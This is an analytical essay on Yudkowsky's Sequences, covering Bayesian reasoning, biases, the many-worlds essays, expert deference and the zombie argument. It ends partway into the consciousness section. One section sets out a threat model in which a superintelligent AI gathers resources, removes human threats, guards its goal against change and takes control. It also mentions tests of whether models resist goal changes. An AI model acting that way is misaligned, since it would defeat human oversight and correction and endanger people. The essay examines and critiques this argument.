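# Rationalist Epistemics, the Sequences and the Case for AI Risk

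## What the Sequences teach and how they lead to AI risk

The Sequences are several hundred essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist. He wrote them mainly between 2006 and 2009, often about one a day. Their readers formed a community whose members call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes. Much of the early concern that advanced AI could cause human extinction also grew out of this readership. Critics say that the methods in the essays, or the way people use them, lead to overconfident conclusions. Defenders reply that the methods are sound and that events have borne out the concern. Judging this dispute requires some knowledge of what the essays teach about probability and bias, and how those lessons led to concern about AI.

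### From a blog to a book

The essays began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum where readers could also publish. In 2015, 333 of the essays appeared in an edited ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with five supplementary pieces and introductions by the editor, Rob Bensinger. In UnHerd (2020), the journalist Tom Chivers, who has written a book about the rationalist community, called the Sequences its founding text. He added that people sometimes accuse the rationalists of being a cult with Yudkowsky as its messiah, which he thinks is false.

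Yudkowsky's own interest was AI all along. He had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and had spent several years trying to get other people involved, with little success. In 2011 he explained that he had decided to go back and teach the basics first. He thought donors would always choose a charity for sick kittens over one for AI research unless they knew about things like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care hardly more about a million victims than about a thousand. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, written by the site's lead moderator, says that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" for the forum was that rationality would help people think about AI, at a time when the subject sounded weird to most of them.

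The Sequences also grew out of a mistake of Yudkowsky's own. In 1997 he set out to prove that building a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, was the right thing to do, because such a mind would know better than people what is right. *The final book of rationality* (2018), part of a reader's summary of the ebook, retells his later account. By that account, he took his skill at defeating other people's arguments as a sign that his own position was correct, and he had never pinned down what he meant by "morality" or "intelligence". Much of the Sequences makes more sense as precautions against repeating that mistake.

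### The methods

For Yudkowsky, the most basic habit is to ask what a belief leads one to expect. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, from July 2007, takes up the riddle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. One person says it does, because the air vibrates, and another says it doesn't, because no brain hears anything. Both would expect a recorder next to the tree to make the same recording, so they are arguing about a word. Yudkowsky allows beliefs about things nobody can see, such as a gravitational acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. Together with a building height of 120 metres, that belief implies that a bowling ball will take about five seconds to fall from the roof (the square root of 2 × 120 / 9.8), which anyone with a clock can check. A belief fails the test if it is compatible with every possible observation.

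Noticing confusion means applying the same habit to one's own explanations. Yudkowsky gives the example of a story he heard in an online chat room, in which a man with chest pains called an ambulance and the paramedics told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky found this odd, but reasoned that they would surely have taken the man if there had been any danger. The man had invented the whole story. Yudkowsky had ignored his slight sense that the explanation was forced, which was evidence that the story was false.

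The Sequences also cover known biases. In *Biases*, his introduction to the ebook, Bensinger uses an urn of seventy white and thirty red balls to distinguish bias from ordinary error. Someone who draws ten balls and guesses the mix from them will often be wrong, but will guess too many white balls about as often as too few. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, every handful from the top will mislead in the same direction, and taking a bigger handful does little to help.

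Most of the biases the essays describe come from research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and those who followed them. One is the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though adding an event to a prediction can never make it more probable, however vivid the added detail.

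The planning fallacy is people's tendency to expect their own projects to take less time than similar projects do. Yudkowsky cites a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline.

Those students had taken the inside view, which is a forecast made from a model of how the particular case works, here the number of pages and free evenings. Their own past record would have given them the outside view, a forecast made from how similar cases have turned out. For essays and building projects, the outside view is usually more accurate. But it depends on knowing which cases are similar, and people disagree about which ones are similar to an unprecedented technology. Hanson wrote a post titled "Beware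 the Inside View", and his disagreement with Yudkowsky over AI was partly about this point.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about eighty of them. But a forecaster who knows only how often it rains in a year can be perfectly calibrated by repeating that figure every day. In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky therefore uses a score that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. The score is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what actually happened. If an event happens with frequency *p* and a person always states *q*, the average score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln (1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. For events that happen 80% of the time, stating 80% gives an average score of −0.50, and stating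 99% gives −0.93. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Measuring calibration or scoring forecasts requires outcomes that someone can observe, and nobody would be left to observe human extinction.

### Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a credence in light of new evidence. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* teaches the rule with a medical problem. Of the women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. The reader has to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer.

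Most doctors put it between 70% and 80%, according to the studies Yudkowsky cites, and only about 15% of them get it right. Counting heads gives the answer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive as well. That makes 1,030 women with a positive result, of whom 80 have cancer, which is 7.8%. As a formula:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

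The doctors confuse the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result, and so overlook how rare the disease is. In the terms rationalists adopted, the 1% is the prior and the 7.8% is the posterior. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio. Here it is about 8.3, because 80% of women with cancer test positive, compared with 9.6% of women without it. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 8.3 gives 8.3 to 99, or 7.8%. A second positive test with errors independent of the first would raise the odds to about 69 to 99, or 41%. Evidence that looks nearly decisive can therefore leave something rare improbable, and a few more pieces of evidence can quickly make it probable.

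The same numbers illustrate another rule, which rationalists call conservation of expected evidence. About 8,970 of the 10,000 women test negative, and 20 of them have cancer, so a negative result lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the original 1%. So nobody can expect, before seeing the evidence, that it will raise their credence on average. Someone who would count a calm year as a sign of hidden danger and a turbulent year as a sign of open danger has broken this rule.

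Bayes' theorem does not supply the prior. Yudkowsky says that priors are right or wrong like anything else, and that one can check them against the world. For mammograms, three studies would be enough: one of women with cancer, one of women without it, and one of how common the disease is. There are no such studies for a machine that nobody has built. Two people can apply the theorem to AI correctly and still disagree widely, because they started from different priors or because they disagree about how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. I don't think this is a defect of the theorem, but it limits how much an appeal to "Bayesian" reasoning can settle.

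### From reasoning to AI

Yudkowsky thought people were making the same mistake about AI that some biologists had made about evolution. These biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, believed that animals would evolve to restrain their own breeding where selection favoured small groups. When experimenters imposed this selection in the laboratory, the animals instead became cannibals and ate immature females in particular. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), from the same reader's summary, observes that Yudkowsky had to write his essays on evolution before he could make this point about AI.

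Yudkowsky makes the argument in general form in "The Design Space of Minds-in-General", from June 2008. He argues that asking what AIs will want is a trick question, because "AI" covers every possible mind except a tiny cluster of human ones. Two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Even among minds that a trillion bits can describe, there are up to two to the trillionth power of them, so a claim that *all* minds behave in some way has that many chances to be false. This arithmetic rules out any proof that intelligence must bring kindness with it. It doesn't give a probability that the AI people build will be unkind, since engineers don't pick designs at random, and a system that learns from human writing may land in an unusual part of the space of possible minds.

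*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from November 2007, is about trying to specify a goal. A man in a wheelchair watches a building burn with his mother inside. He owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. He can't instruct it in English, so he sets it to favour futures in which his mother is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch excludes one disaster and leaves the others, because he cares about her life, her health, her state of mind, the dog, the neighbours and other things, with no obvious end to the list. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

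Later readers took the story as a prediction that machines would fail to *understand* what people want, which modern language models seem to refute. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky rejects this reading. He says that the story is about how much an AI's goal has to contain, and that he never held that a superintelligence would be unable to predict human values. Some of his critics answer that the progress still matters. If a model can judge outcomes much as a person would, then specifying the goal looks easier than the essay implied, even if getting an AI to adopt it stays hard. I think they have a point about specifying the goal, and that the argument now depends mainly on the difficulty of getting an AI to adopt it. The Outcome Pump doesn't illustrate that difficulty, because the device adopts whatever goal its owner enters.

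The last of the three essays, *Value is Fragile*, from January 2009, asks how bad a near miss would be. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky expects some readers to object that any intelligent being would tire of this. He replies that the human taste for novelty is a quirk of evolution. A machine that maximises some quantity would explore only as long as exploring helped to increase it, and then repeat the best thing it had found. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. The example assumes a single mind with a fixed goal and nobody able to correct it, and a reader who doubts those assumptions will find less to fear in a near miss.

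Yudkowsky says in the same essay that its thesis rests on 75% of his posts on Overcoming Bias, and that he might write up the whole diagram some week. The argument, pieced together from the essays and his explanations of them, is roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence is not the limit. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, far faster hardware is physically possible, and there is no reason to think that evolution found the best design for a general intelligence on its first try.
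2. An AI much more capable than people, especially one that can improve its own design, could take control of the future from them.
3. Intelligence does not bring human values with it. A very capable planner can pursue nearly any goal, including one as empty as making paperclips.
4. Nearly any goal gives such a planner reasons to gather resources, to remove threats and to keep its goal as it is. Humans use resources and could be a threat.
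5. Human values are intricate, and losing even one of them could ruin the outcome. So unless people learn how to make an AI want the right things before they build a very powerful one, they should expect catastrophe.

Bayes' theorem is not in the list. The methods are used earlier, to remove the assumption that a clever machine would naturally see things our way. The rest of the argument is an inside view, a model of how minds and goals work. Some parts of this model are better supported than others. Few people dispute that hardware can be faster than neurons. The claim that an AI would protect its goal is less firmly established. Yudkowsky defends it by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't now want people to die. In 2011 Yudkowsky conceded that he could not turn this into a formal proof, since the existing mathematics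 of rational choice breaks down when an agent reasons about rewriting itself. He and others used puzzles about betting to address whether an advanced AI must behave like a maximiser with a fixed goal at all. He debated Hanson about how suddenly an AI would gain its power.

### What a critic may be attacking

Objections to "the rationalists" on AI tend not to distinguish between the rules as written, Yudkowsky's own use of them, and the community's practice. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others.

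Most of the rules did not originate with Yudkowsky. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* reports that in 2014 he estimated the Sequences were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas one could find elsewhere by looking hard, and 15% original. A critic who attacks probability theory or the planning fallacy is disputing textbook statistics and psychology. The rules about when a careful amateur may overrule the experts, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a series on quantum physics, are more open to criticism.

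Yudkowsky can state a rule correctly and still break it, as he says he did in the case of the man with chest pains. If his forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong, that would be a reason to trust his other forecasts less, but not to doubt Bayes' theorem.

The community's practice is harder to describe. LessWrong's moderators expect newcomers to know the fundamentals in the Sequences, or at least not to contradict them, and they hold first posts on AI to an especially high standard. They also tell newcomers that they may question the common positions if they engage with the existing arguments. Chivers praises the resulting community as a place where people disagree calmly and in good faith. But a shared canon makes it easy to defer, adopting a view because of who holds it rather than because of the argument for it. A member who fears extinction mainly because Yudkowsky does is ignoring what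 Yudkowsky taught. The member isn't solely to blame, though, because a course in reasoning is flawed if it often leaves its students reasoning no better than before.

Yudkowsky admits something close to this in the preface he wrote for the ebook in February 2015. His largest mistake, he writes, was failing to see that the hard part of learning this way of thinking is practising it, and that knowing the theory is not enough. His next largest was to use big, abstract problems as examples instead of helping people with everyday ones. He also wrote too much about belief and too little about action, and organised the material badly. He was openly contemptuous of ideas he thought stupid, and now worried more about building communities in which mockery of low-status outsiders is normal. All five faults concern teaching, emphasis or tone, and he withdraws none of the claims about AI. He writes that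 the essays seem to have helped surprisingly many people, and to a surprising degree, though not reliably.

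## The many-worlds essays and the right to overrule experts

In the spring of 2008 Yudkowsky, who is not a physicist, wrote a long series of essays on quantum mechanics. He argued that many physicists had misjudged their own theory, and that a reader who understood probability could see this without waiting for an experiment. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked him why he was writing so much about physics. *The Dilemma*, from May of that year, gives part of the answer. Yudkowsky wanted a clear case in which the rules of science and the rules of probability lead to different conclusions, and issues in physics can be more clear-cut than those in healthcare or economics.

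### What an interpretation is

Physicists describe a particle with a wavefunction, a mathematical object that changes over time according to an equation Erwin Schrödinger devised in 1926. Suppose a photon meets a half-silvered mirror. According to the equation, the photon enters a superposition, a combination of passing through and reflecting. This is more than ignorance about which path it took, because if further mirrors bring the two paths back together, they interfere, and the results depend on both. Yet a physicist who puts a detector on each path always finds that exactly one has clicked.

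The equation alone doesn't predict that only one detector will click. If it also governs the detectors and the physicist, they too enter a superposition, in which one version of the physicist sees the first detector click and another version sees the second. To avoid this, many textbooks add a rule called collapse, under which every part of the wavefunction except one vanishes when someone makes a measurement. Under the Born rule, the chance that a particular part survives is the square of its size.

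An interpretation of quantum mechanics is an account of what this mathematics describes in the physical world. The interpretations broadly predict the same experimental results. The Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s, treats the observer as separate from the quantum system and holds that a particle has definite properties only once someone measures them. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed leaving collapse out of the theory. In his view, later named "many worlds", both versions of the physicist exist. Neither notices the other, because so many particles now differ between them that the interference is far too small to detect, a process physicists call decoherence.

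### The argument for many worlds

A common objection to Everett's many-worlds interpretation is that it violates Occam's razor, the advice not to multiply entities beyond necessity. In *Decoherence is Simple*, Yudkowsky replies that simplicity should be measured by the length of a theory's description. He takes this measure from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction in which every hypothesis is a computer program. A program of *L* bits has a prior probability of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves it. The memory the program uses when it runs does not affect this probability. A short program that generates countless worlds is therefore simpler than a longer one that generates a single world.

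He adds that a version of Occam's razor that counts objects has a bad record. People once used it to argue against the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies, because that meant so many stars. It would also favour the theory that a spaceship vanishes once the expansion of the universe puts it out of reach for ever, since that theory has the fewest objects. Nobody needs to believe this, because making the ship vanish takes an extra law of physics.

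For Yudkowsky, collapse is a law of the same kind. *If Many-Worlds Had Come First* imagines an Earth where physicists have believed in many worlds since the 1920s, and Huve Erett proposes collapse to Biels Nohr. Nohr asks what counts as a measurement. Erett drops the word and writes that collapse happens when a superposition gets "too large", perhaps at 50 microns. A student then reports a superposition of that size, and Erett changes the threshold to whatever will fit the results. Nohr complains that collapse would be the only fundamental law in physics to act faster than light, and the only one that physicists believed without evidence to determine how it worked.

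The argument uses Bayes' theorem to get from simplicity to belief. Yudkowsky says one could write the two hypotheses as programs and count the lines, though he doesn't do so. If collapse added 20 bits, for example, the prior odds would be 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of many worlds. Since the two theories predict the same results, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no experiment would change these odds.

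A traditionally trained scientist would wait for a new prediction and a successful test. In *The Dilemma* Yudkowsky grants that this habit is useful because it stops people from adding angels to theories just because they find angels elegant. But he thinks physicists who reject many worlds are following the rules of science correctly, and that the rules are therefore at fault. He asks readers to choose between "Science" and "Bayes".

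*Many Worlds, One Best Guess* adds an argument from relativity. Two physicists, light-years apart, each measure one of a pair of entangled photons, with their instruments set 20 degrees apart. Each physicist gets each of the two possible results half the time, but when they meet, the chance that their results match is about 12%. Bell's theorem rules out the explanation that the photons carried these results from the start. Yudkowsky argues that if each measurement has only one outcome, something must pass between the photons faster than light. Under many-worlds, every outcome happens, so the results need only pair up correctly when the physicists meet.

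He concludes that "Many-worlds wins outright given our current state of evidence." He says the debate should have ended fifty years earlier, and that many-worlds is more obvious to him than the claim that spinning black holes conserve angular momentum.

### What the argument leaves open

Yudkowsky concedes in the same essay that there is "no known reason for the Born probabilities". Suppose an experiment has two outcomes, which physicists observe 90% and 10% of the time. If each run splits the world in two, ten runs produce 1,024 histories. Only 56 of these, or 5.5%, contain the common outcome at least eight times, so a physicist who expected to be in a typical history would predict about five occurrences. In the laboratory, the common outcome occurs at least eight times in 93% of ten-run series.

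Counting histories is a crude method, and Yudkowsky points out that the world doesn't split neatly in two at each measurement. He hopes that a better understanding of observers will explain the probabilities without a new law. He mentions Robin Hanson's idea that large worlds interfere with very small ones, and he distrusts attempts by David Deutsch, David Wallace and others to derive the Born rule from decision theory. He also has Nohr object that Erett hasn't explained the rule either, only attached it to a mysterious process. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that collapse solves the puzzle. But defenders of many-worlds also have to explain what a 90% probability means when both outcomes are certain to happen, which is clear in a collapse theory because only one does.

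This matters for the count of bits because a program in Solomonoff's scheme has to predict the data an observer will see, and the observer sees one click after another. Everett's equation generates all the histories at once. To predict the clicks, the program needs something more, perhaps a rule for picking out one history with the right frequencies. Nobody can say how much shorter the complete program would be until someone has written it. A commenter under *The Dilemma* made a similar complaint in 2008, that many worlds can't make the predictions collapse theories can. Another noted that the length of a program depends on the programming language, which Solomonoff's scheme leaves open.

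Erett is also a weak opponent. Since the late 1980s some physicists have worked on spontaneous-collapse theories, which alter Schrödinger's equation so that wavefunctions collapse by themselves, more readily when many particles are involved. These theories don't need an observer, and experiments can look for the alteration, though none has found it. David Bohm's theory of 1952 has no collapse. Its particles always have definite positions, and the wavefunction guides them. Both approaches add something to the bare equation, so Yudkowsky could still call them more complicated, and both are hard to reconcile with relativity, but they do explain why there is only one click.

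Yudkowsky means his argument from relativity to defeat every single-world theory, but it has less force against epistemic interpretations, on which the wavefunction describes information and collapse is what happens when somebody learns something. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025), a comparison of the main interpretations in Nature, lists the avoidance of faster-than-light influences as an advantage of both these views and many worlds. Epistemic views give up an objective description of reality, and some versions give up describing an external world at all. Yudkowsky calls this a "Get Out of Jail Free card". He may be right, but he is then rejecting a rival because he finds what it gives up unacceptable, and other physicists reject many worlds because they find its implications unacceptable. A reader of the essays also pointed him to Carlton Caves, Christopher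 Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, who developed a Bayesian approach to quantum mechanics and reject many worlds.

Some people who know the subject accept much of Yudkowsky's argument but object to his confidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, agrees that Everett's view doesn't violate Occam's razor and is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics, provided that the theory covers the whole universe and no later discovery changes it. He still finds the step from laboratory interference to other worlds "brittle". On LessWrong, *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation* argues that every existing interpretation is unfinished and muddled, and that physicists should make them exact before anyone picks a favourite. Yudkowsky may well be right that many worlds deserves more credence than physicists gave it for decades, but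 the unsolved problem of probability is a good reason not to treat it as settled.

### How physicists divide

For its 2025 survey, Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited those at a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland. More than 1,100 people answered. Gibney's article on the results, reprinted in Scientific American as *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, reports that 36% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% epistemic views, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohm's theory and 4% spontaneous collapse. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct. The others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

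Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough. A vote can't settle the question anyway, and Yudkowsky argued that physicists disagreed with him because they had learned the wrong standards and because collapse happened to be proposed first. The survey slightly supports his explanation. Among respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics, only 20% chose Copenhagen. Robert Spekkens, a physicist who studies quantum foundations, told Nature that many advocates of Copenhagen accept its philosophy without examining it.

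But specialists who do examine the question haven't converged on many worlds. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes an earlier poll of 33 physicists, philosophers and mathematicians at a conference on the subject, whose opinions also diverged widely. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down the Nature results by career stage and shows that every generation was divided, so the disagreement isn't a matter of older physicists holding out against younger ones. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the only remaining question was how long people would take to update, but seventeen years later about one respondent in seven in the Nature survey preferred many worlds.

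### Hallquist's charge and Alexander's reply

In 2015 the blogger Chris (Topher) Hallquist accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality" and of having "crackpot tendencies". His main examples were the quantum essays and Yudkowsky's views on philosophy, diet and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Hallquist accepted that many worlds was a reasonable position and that a dedicated amateur could sometimes hold strong views where experts disagree. But he complained that Yudkowsky hadn't pointed readers to physicists who disagreed with him.

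His broader objection concerned the choice between Science and Bayes. Even if an ideal reasoner wouldn't need the rules of science, people are not ideal reasoners. Hallquist compared dropping the rules to abolishing the police because Superman, if he existed, would make them unnecessary. Science relies on social rules such as peer review because even the best individuals fool themselves. He suggested that those rules may be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on hard questions.

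Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, answered in August 2015 with *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. He has the stronger case on the specific complaint. Yudkowsky warns in the opening post of the quantum series that a sizable community of scientists disagrees, and in a comment he told readers to consult a textbook or a physicist they trusted. Deutsch, an Oxford physicist, defends many worlds in equally strong terms. Alexander also objects to judging a whole community by its founder's opinions.

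The same passages show a weakness in how Yudkowsky checked his own reasoning. In his warning, he described his realist view as probably the majority one among theoretical physicists, but in the 2025 survey 36% of respondents thought the wavefunction was real. He also wrote that he relied on Aaronson, Hanson and thousands of readers not having told him his physics was wrong. Their silence was some evidence that he had explained the physics correctly, but no evidence for the inference to many worlds, which Aaronson disputes.

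Alexander answers the broader objection by saying that rationalists want science to be stricter. He cites a well-conducted meta-analysis of experiments on psychic powers that found an effect with a p-value of about 10^(−10), meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such results. He argues that scientists are right not to believe it, because psychic powers are so improbable to begin with that a flaw in the studies is the better explanation, and that scientists who reason this way are already using a prior. He adds that experts need skill in reasoning too. Two leading psychiatrists who taught him gave opposite answers to his patients' questions, and each thought his own answer obvious.

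This is a good defence of using priors, but it covers only part of what Yudkowsky did. In Alexander's example, a prior is a reason to withhold belief until there is much better evidence, whereas in the quantum essays it is a reason to stop arguing when experiments can't distinguish the theories. Hallquist's point about Superman applies more to the second use, because a mistake in the prior will never be discovered. Alexander says that he finds Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time" and that he would have endorsed a critique limited to that.

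### When an individual can beat the experts

Yudkowsky gave a general answer in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, starts from the economics of efficient markets. Nobody should expect to predict Microsoft's share price in two months better than the market does, because thousands of well-paid people are looking for errors in the price. Anyone who finds one can profit by trading on it, and the trading corrects the error. Similarly, a banknote that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake, because someone would have picked up a real one.

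He argues that the same reasoning holds wherever many capable people are looking for an error, would profit from finding it, and have the power to correct it. An outsider who thinks he has found an error there should doubt himself. Where one of these conditions fails, an obvious error can last for years. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he had accused of creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. A committee controlled the money supply, and its members earned no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who saw the mistake couldn't correct it or profit from it, because they had no control over the policy and share prices already reflected it.

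Yudkowsky took the criticism from economists' blogs, trusting writers, such as Scott Sumner, whose empirical predictions he had seen come true. In 2013 the bank changed course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that Japan's real output then grew by 2.3%, after a trend of decline, and treats this as a successful test of his judgement.

The figures don't support this. Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), found in the official data that real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in trend afterwards, and inflation didn't settle at the bank's 2% target. Barnett doesn't think printing more money was wrong. A defender of Yudkowsky might say that the bank didn't print enough, but in that case nobody has tested the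 policy he wanted. Either way, the example no longer shows events proving an outsider right over the experts.

The reasoning about incentives also applies outside Japan. Aaronson agrees in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that contrarian views make sense where badly designed incentives stop even insiders who know better from acting. In quantum physics, the incentives are mixed. Nobody wins a prize for adopting an interpretation that predicts nothing new, and Everett left academic physics after Bohr failed to take him seriously. But a physicist who derived the Born rule to everyone's satisfaction, or found an experiment to separate the interpretations, would become famous. Bad incentives also show only that the experts could be wrong. Believing that a particular outsider is right requires further evidence, such as the record of predictions that Yudkowsky looked for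 in the bloggers. Interpretations of quantum mechanics offer hardly any chance to build such a record.

### The case for modesty

The book argues against modest epistemology, the view that one should rarely depart from the opinion of experts or of equally informed people. *Inadequacy and Modesty* quotes an extreme version from the software developer Hal Finney. Finney argues that most people would be right more often if they adopted the majority view on most questions, so everyone should start from it. He thinks that finding one's own opinion sound is not a good enough reason to depart from the majority view, because everyone finds their own opinion sound.

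The main argument, as an Oxford effective altruist put it to Yudkowsky, is that if someone says something that seems wrong, you may conclude that their standards of reasoning are poor, but they can conclude the same about you. In a related theorem, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once each knows exactly what the other believes. If two people do keep disagreeing, either at least one has made a mistake or they started from different priors, and neither can assume the mistake was the other's.

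Yudkowsky replies that experts vary in quality and that people can learn something about how good they are. In *The Dilemma* he repeats Michael Vassar's joke that it is lucky most people believe in God, since otherwise it would be very hard to reject the arguments for following the majority. Modesty is also hard to apply when experts disagree, because one must still judge whom to copy. Someone who copied the Nature survey would give many worlds a credence of about 15%, but someone who copied only the specialists in foundations might give a different figure.

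Still, the symmetry argument is strong where nobody has a track record. Yudkowsky's own record of overruling experts includes a clear failure. He endorsed the science writer Gary Taubes, who blamed refined carbohydrates for obesity and accused nutrition scientists of ignoring their own evidence. In the book he counts this among the contrarian claims on which he "turned out to be badly wrong".

### From physics to AI

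AI is one of the book's opening examples. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 a great deal of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, by which he means designs and goals that remain safe as capabilities grow. He asks whether he should have inferred from the lack of academic work that there was nothing useful to do. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a supplement to the book, presents his AI work as a case study in the same ideas. Many researchers have since taken up the subject, which suggests that he was right to think the field had neglected it, though it doesn't show that he was right about the answer.

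His answer, that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would very probably kill everyone, goes well beyond what most experts would accept. As with many worlds, he thinks the argument is strong enough to settle the matter before any decisive experiment, but the reason for not waiting is different. Experiments can't easily separate the interpretations of quantum mechanics because they predict nearly the same results. Theories about advanced AI predict very different results, but the experiment that would decide between them is to build the machine, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody would survive to record the outcome. Researchers can test parts of the argument on weaker systems, for instance whether a model resists changes to its goals, but they can't be sure that a much more capable system would behave the same way.

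Yudkowsky describes physics as the easy case. He chose it because its hypotheses are exact enough to compare as computer programs and nobody disputes the evidence. The evidence about AI is disputed, and nobody can write "a superintelligence would seize power" and its denial as two programs and compare their lengths. If his method made him overconfident about quantum mechanics, it is more likely to do so about AI, where the hypotheses are vague and the prior is largely a matter of judgement.

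*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, by a former member of the forum, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that a good scientist first asks how uncertain a calculated probability is, and that if the uncertainty is too great, "the data supports no conclusions". That is sound advice about interpretations of quantum mechanics, where little depends on the answer and physicists can leave the question open. But companies building more capable AI are already assuming that the risk is acceptable. Someone far less confident of catastrophe than Yudkowsky, who put the chance at 10%, could reasonably want them to stop.

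## Disputes over consciousness and decision theory

In his last year at school, Matthew Adelstein built a debating case on the many-worlds interpretation, largely because he had read Yudkowsky's quantum essays. By August 2023, when he was a philosophy undergraduate blogging as Bentham's Bulldog, he had changed his mind about Yudkowsky. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, he wrote that Yudkowsky sounded convincing on subjects Adelstein knew nothing about, but unreasonable on nearly every subject he did know. Adelstein wanted people to stop deferring to Yudkowsky, though not to stop reading him. He credits Yudkowsky with raising the alarm about a genuine risk from AI, and later reviewed his 2025 book on that risk. The essay's three examples concern the nature of consciousness, decision theory, and animal minds.

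### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is identical to a person, atom for atom, but has no conscious experience. It would still sniff roasting coffee and say it loves the smell. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, but the philosopher David Chalmers uses the idea to argue against physicalism, the view that consciousness is entirely a matter of physical processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry gives the argument in its simplest form.

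1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that someone could fill in the details for ever without running into a contradiction.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this sense is possible.
3. Therefore zombies are possible.

Physicalism implies that if God created every particle and every physical law, consciousness would come with them. If a zombie world is possible, physicalism is false, because God would still have to add consciousness.

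Yudkowsky's reply, *Zombies! Zombies?* (April 2008), suggests that the zombie argument may be "the most deranged idea in all of philosophy". Most of the reply attacks epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces consciousness but consciousness has no physical effects. When people introspect and say aloud "I am aware that I am aware", their awareness seems to be one of the causes of the words. Chalmers's zombie twin would say the same words and write the same books about consciousness, for the same physical reasons. If epiphenomenalism is true, those reasons have nothing to do with consciousness in our world either, and it is a lucky accident that the books are right. Yudkowsky treats this accident as an extra assumption, which lowers the theory's prior probability. He thinks even Descartes's soul, which at least moves the body, is a simpler idea.

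Chalmers replied in the comments, "I endorse Z, but I don't endorse E", where Z is the claim that zombies are possible and E is epiphenomenalism. In his view, the zombie argument leaves three options open: epiphenomenalism; interactionism, on which a nonphysical consciousness affects matter; and Russellian monism, roughly the idea that consciousness, or something like it, is the inner nature of the stuff whose behaviour physics describes. Refuting epiphenomenalism would still leave the other two, neither of which is physicalist.

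Adelstein illustrates the point with Casper, an undetectable spirit who makes a planet disappear every thousand years by wishing it. If Casper ceased to exist, the planets would stop disappearing. But one can describe a world without him in which the same planets disappear on the same dates. Likewise, a zombie world copies every physical event in ours, and it need not be what would remain if someone removed consciousness.

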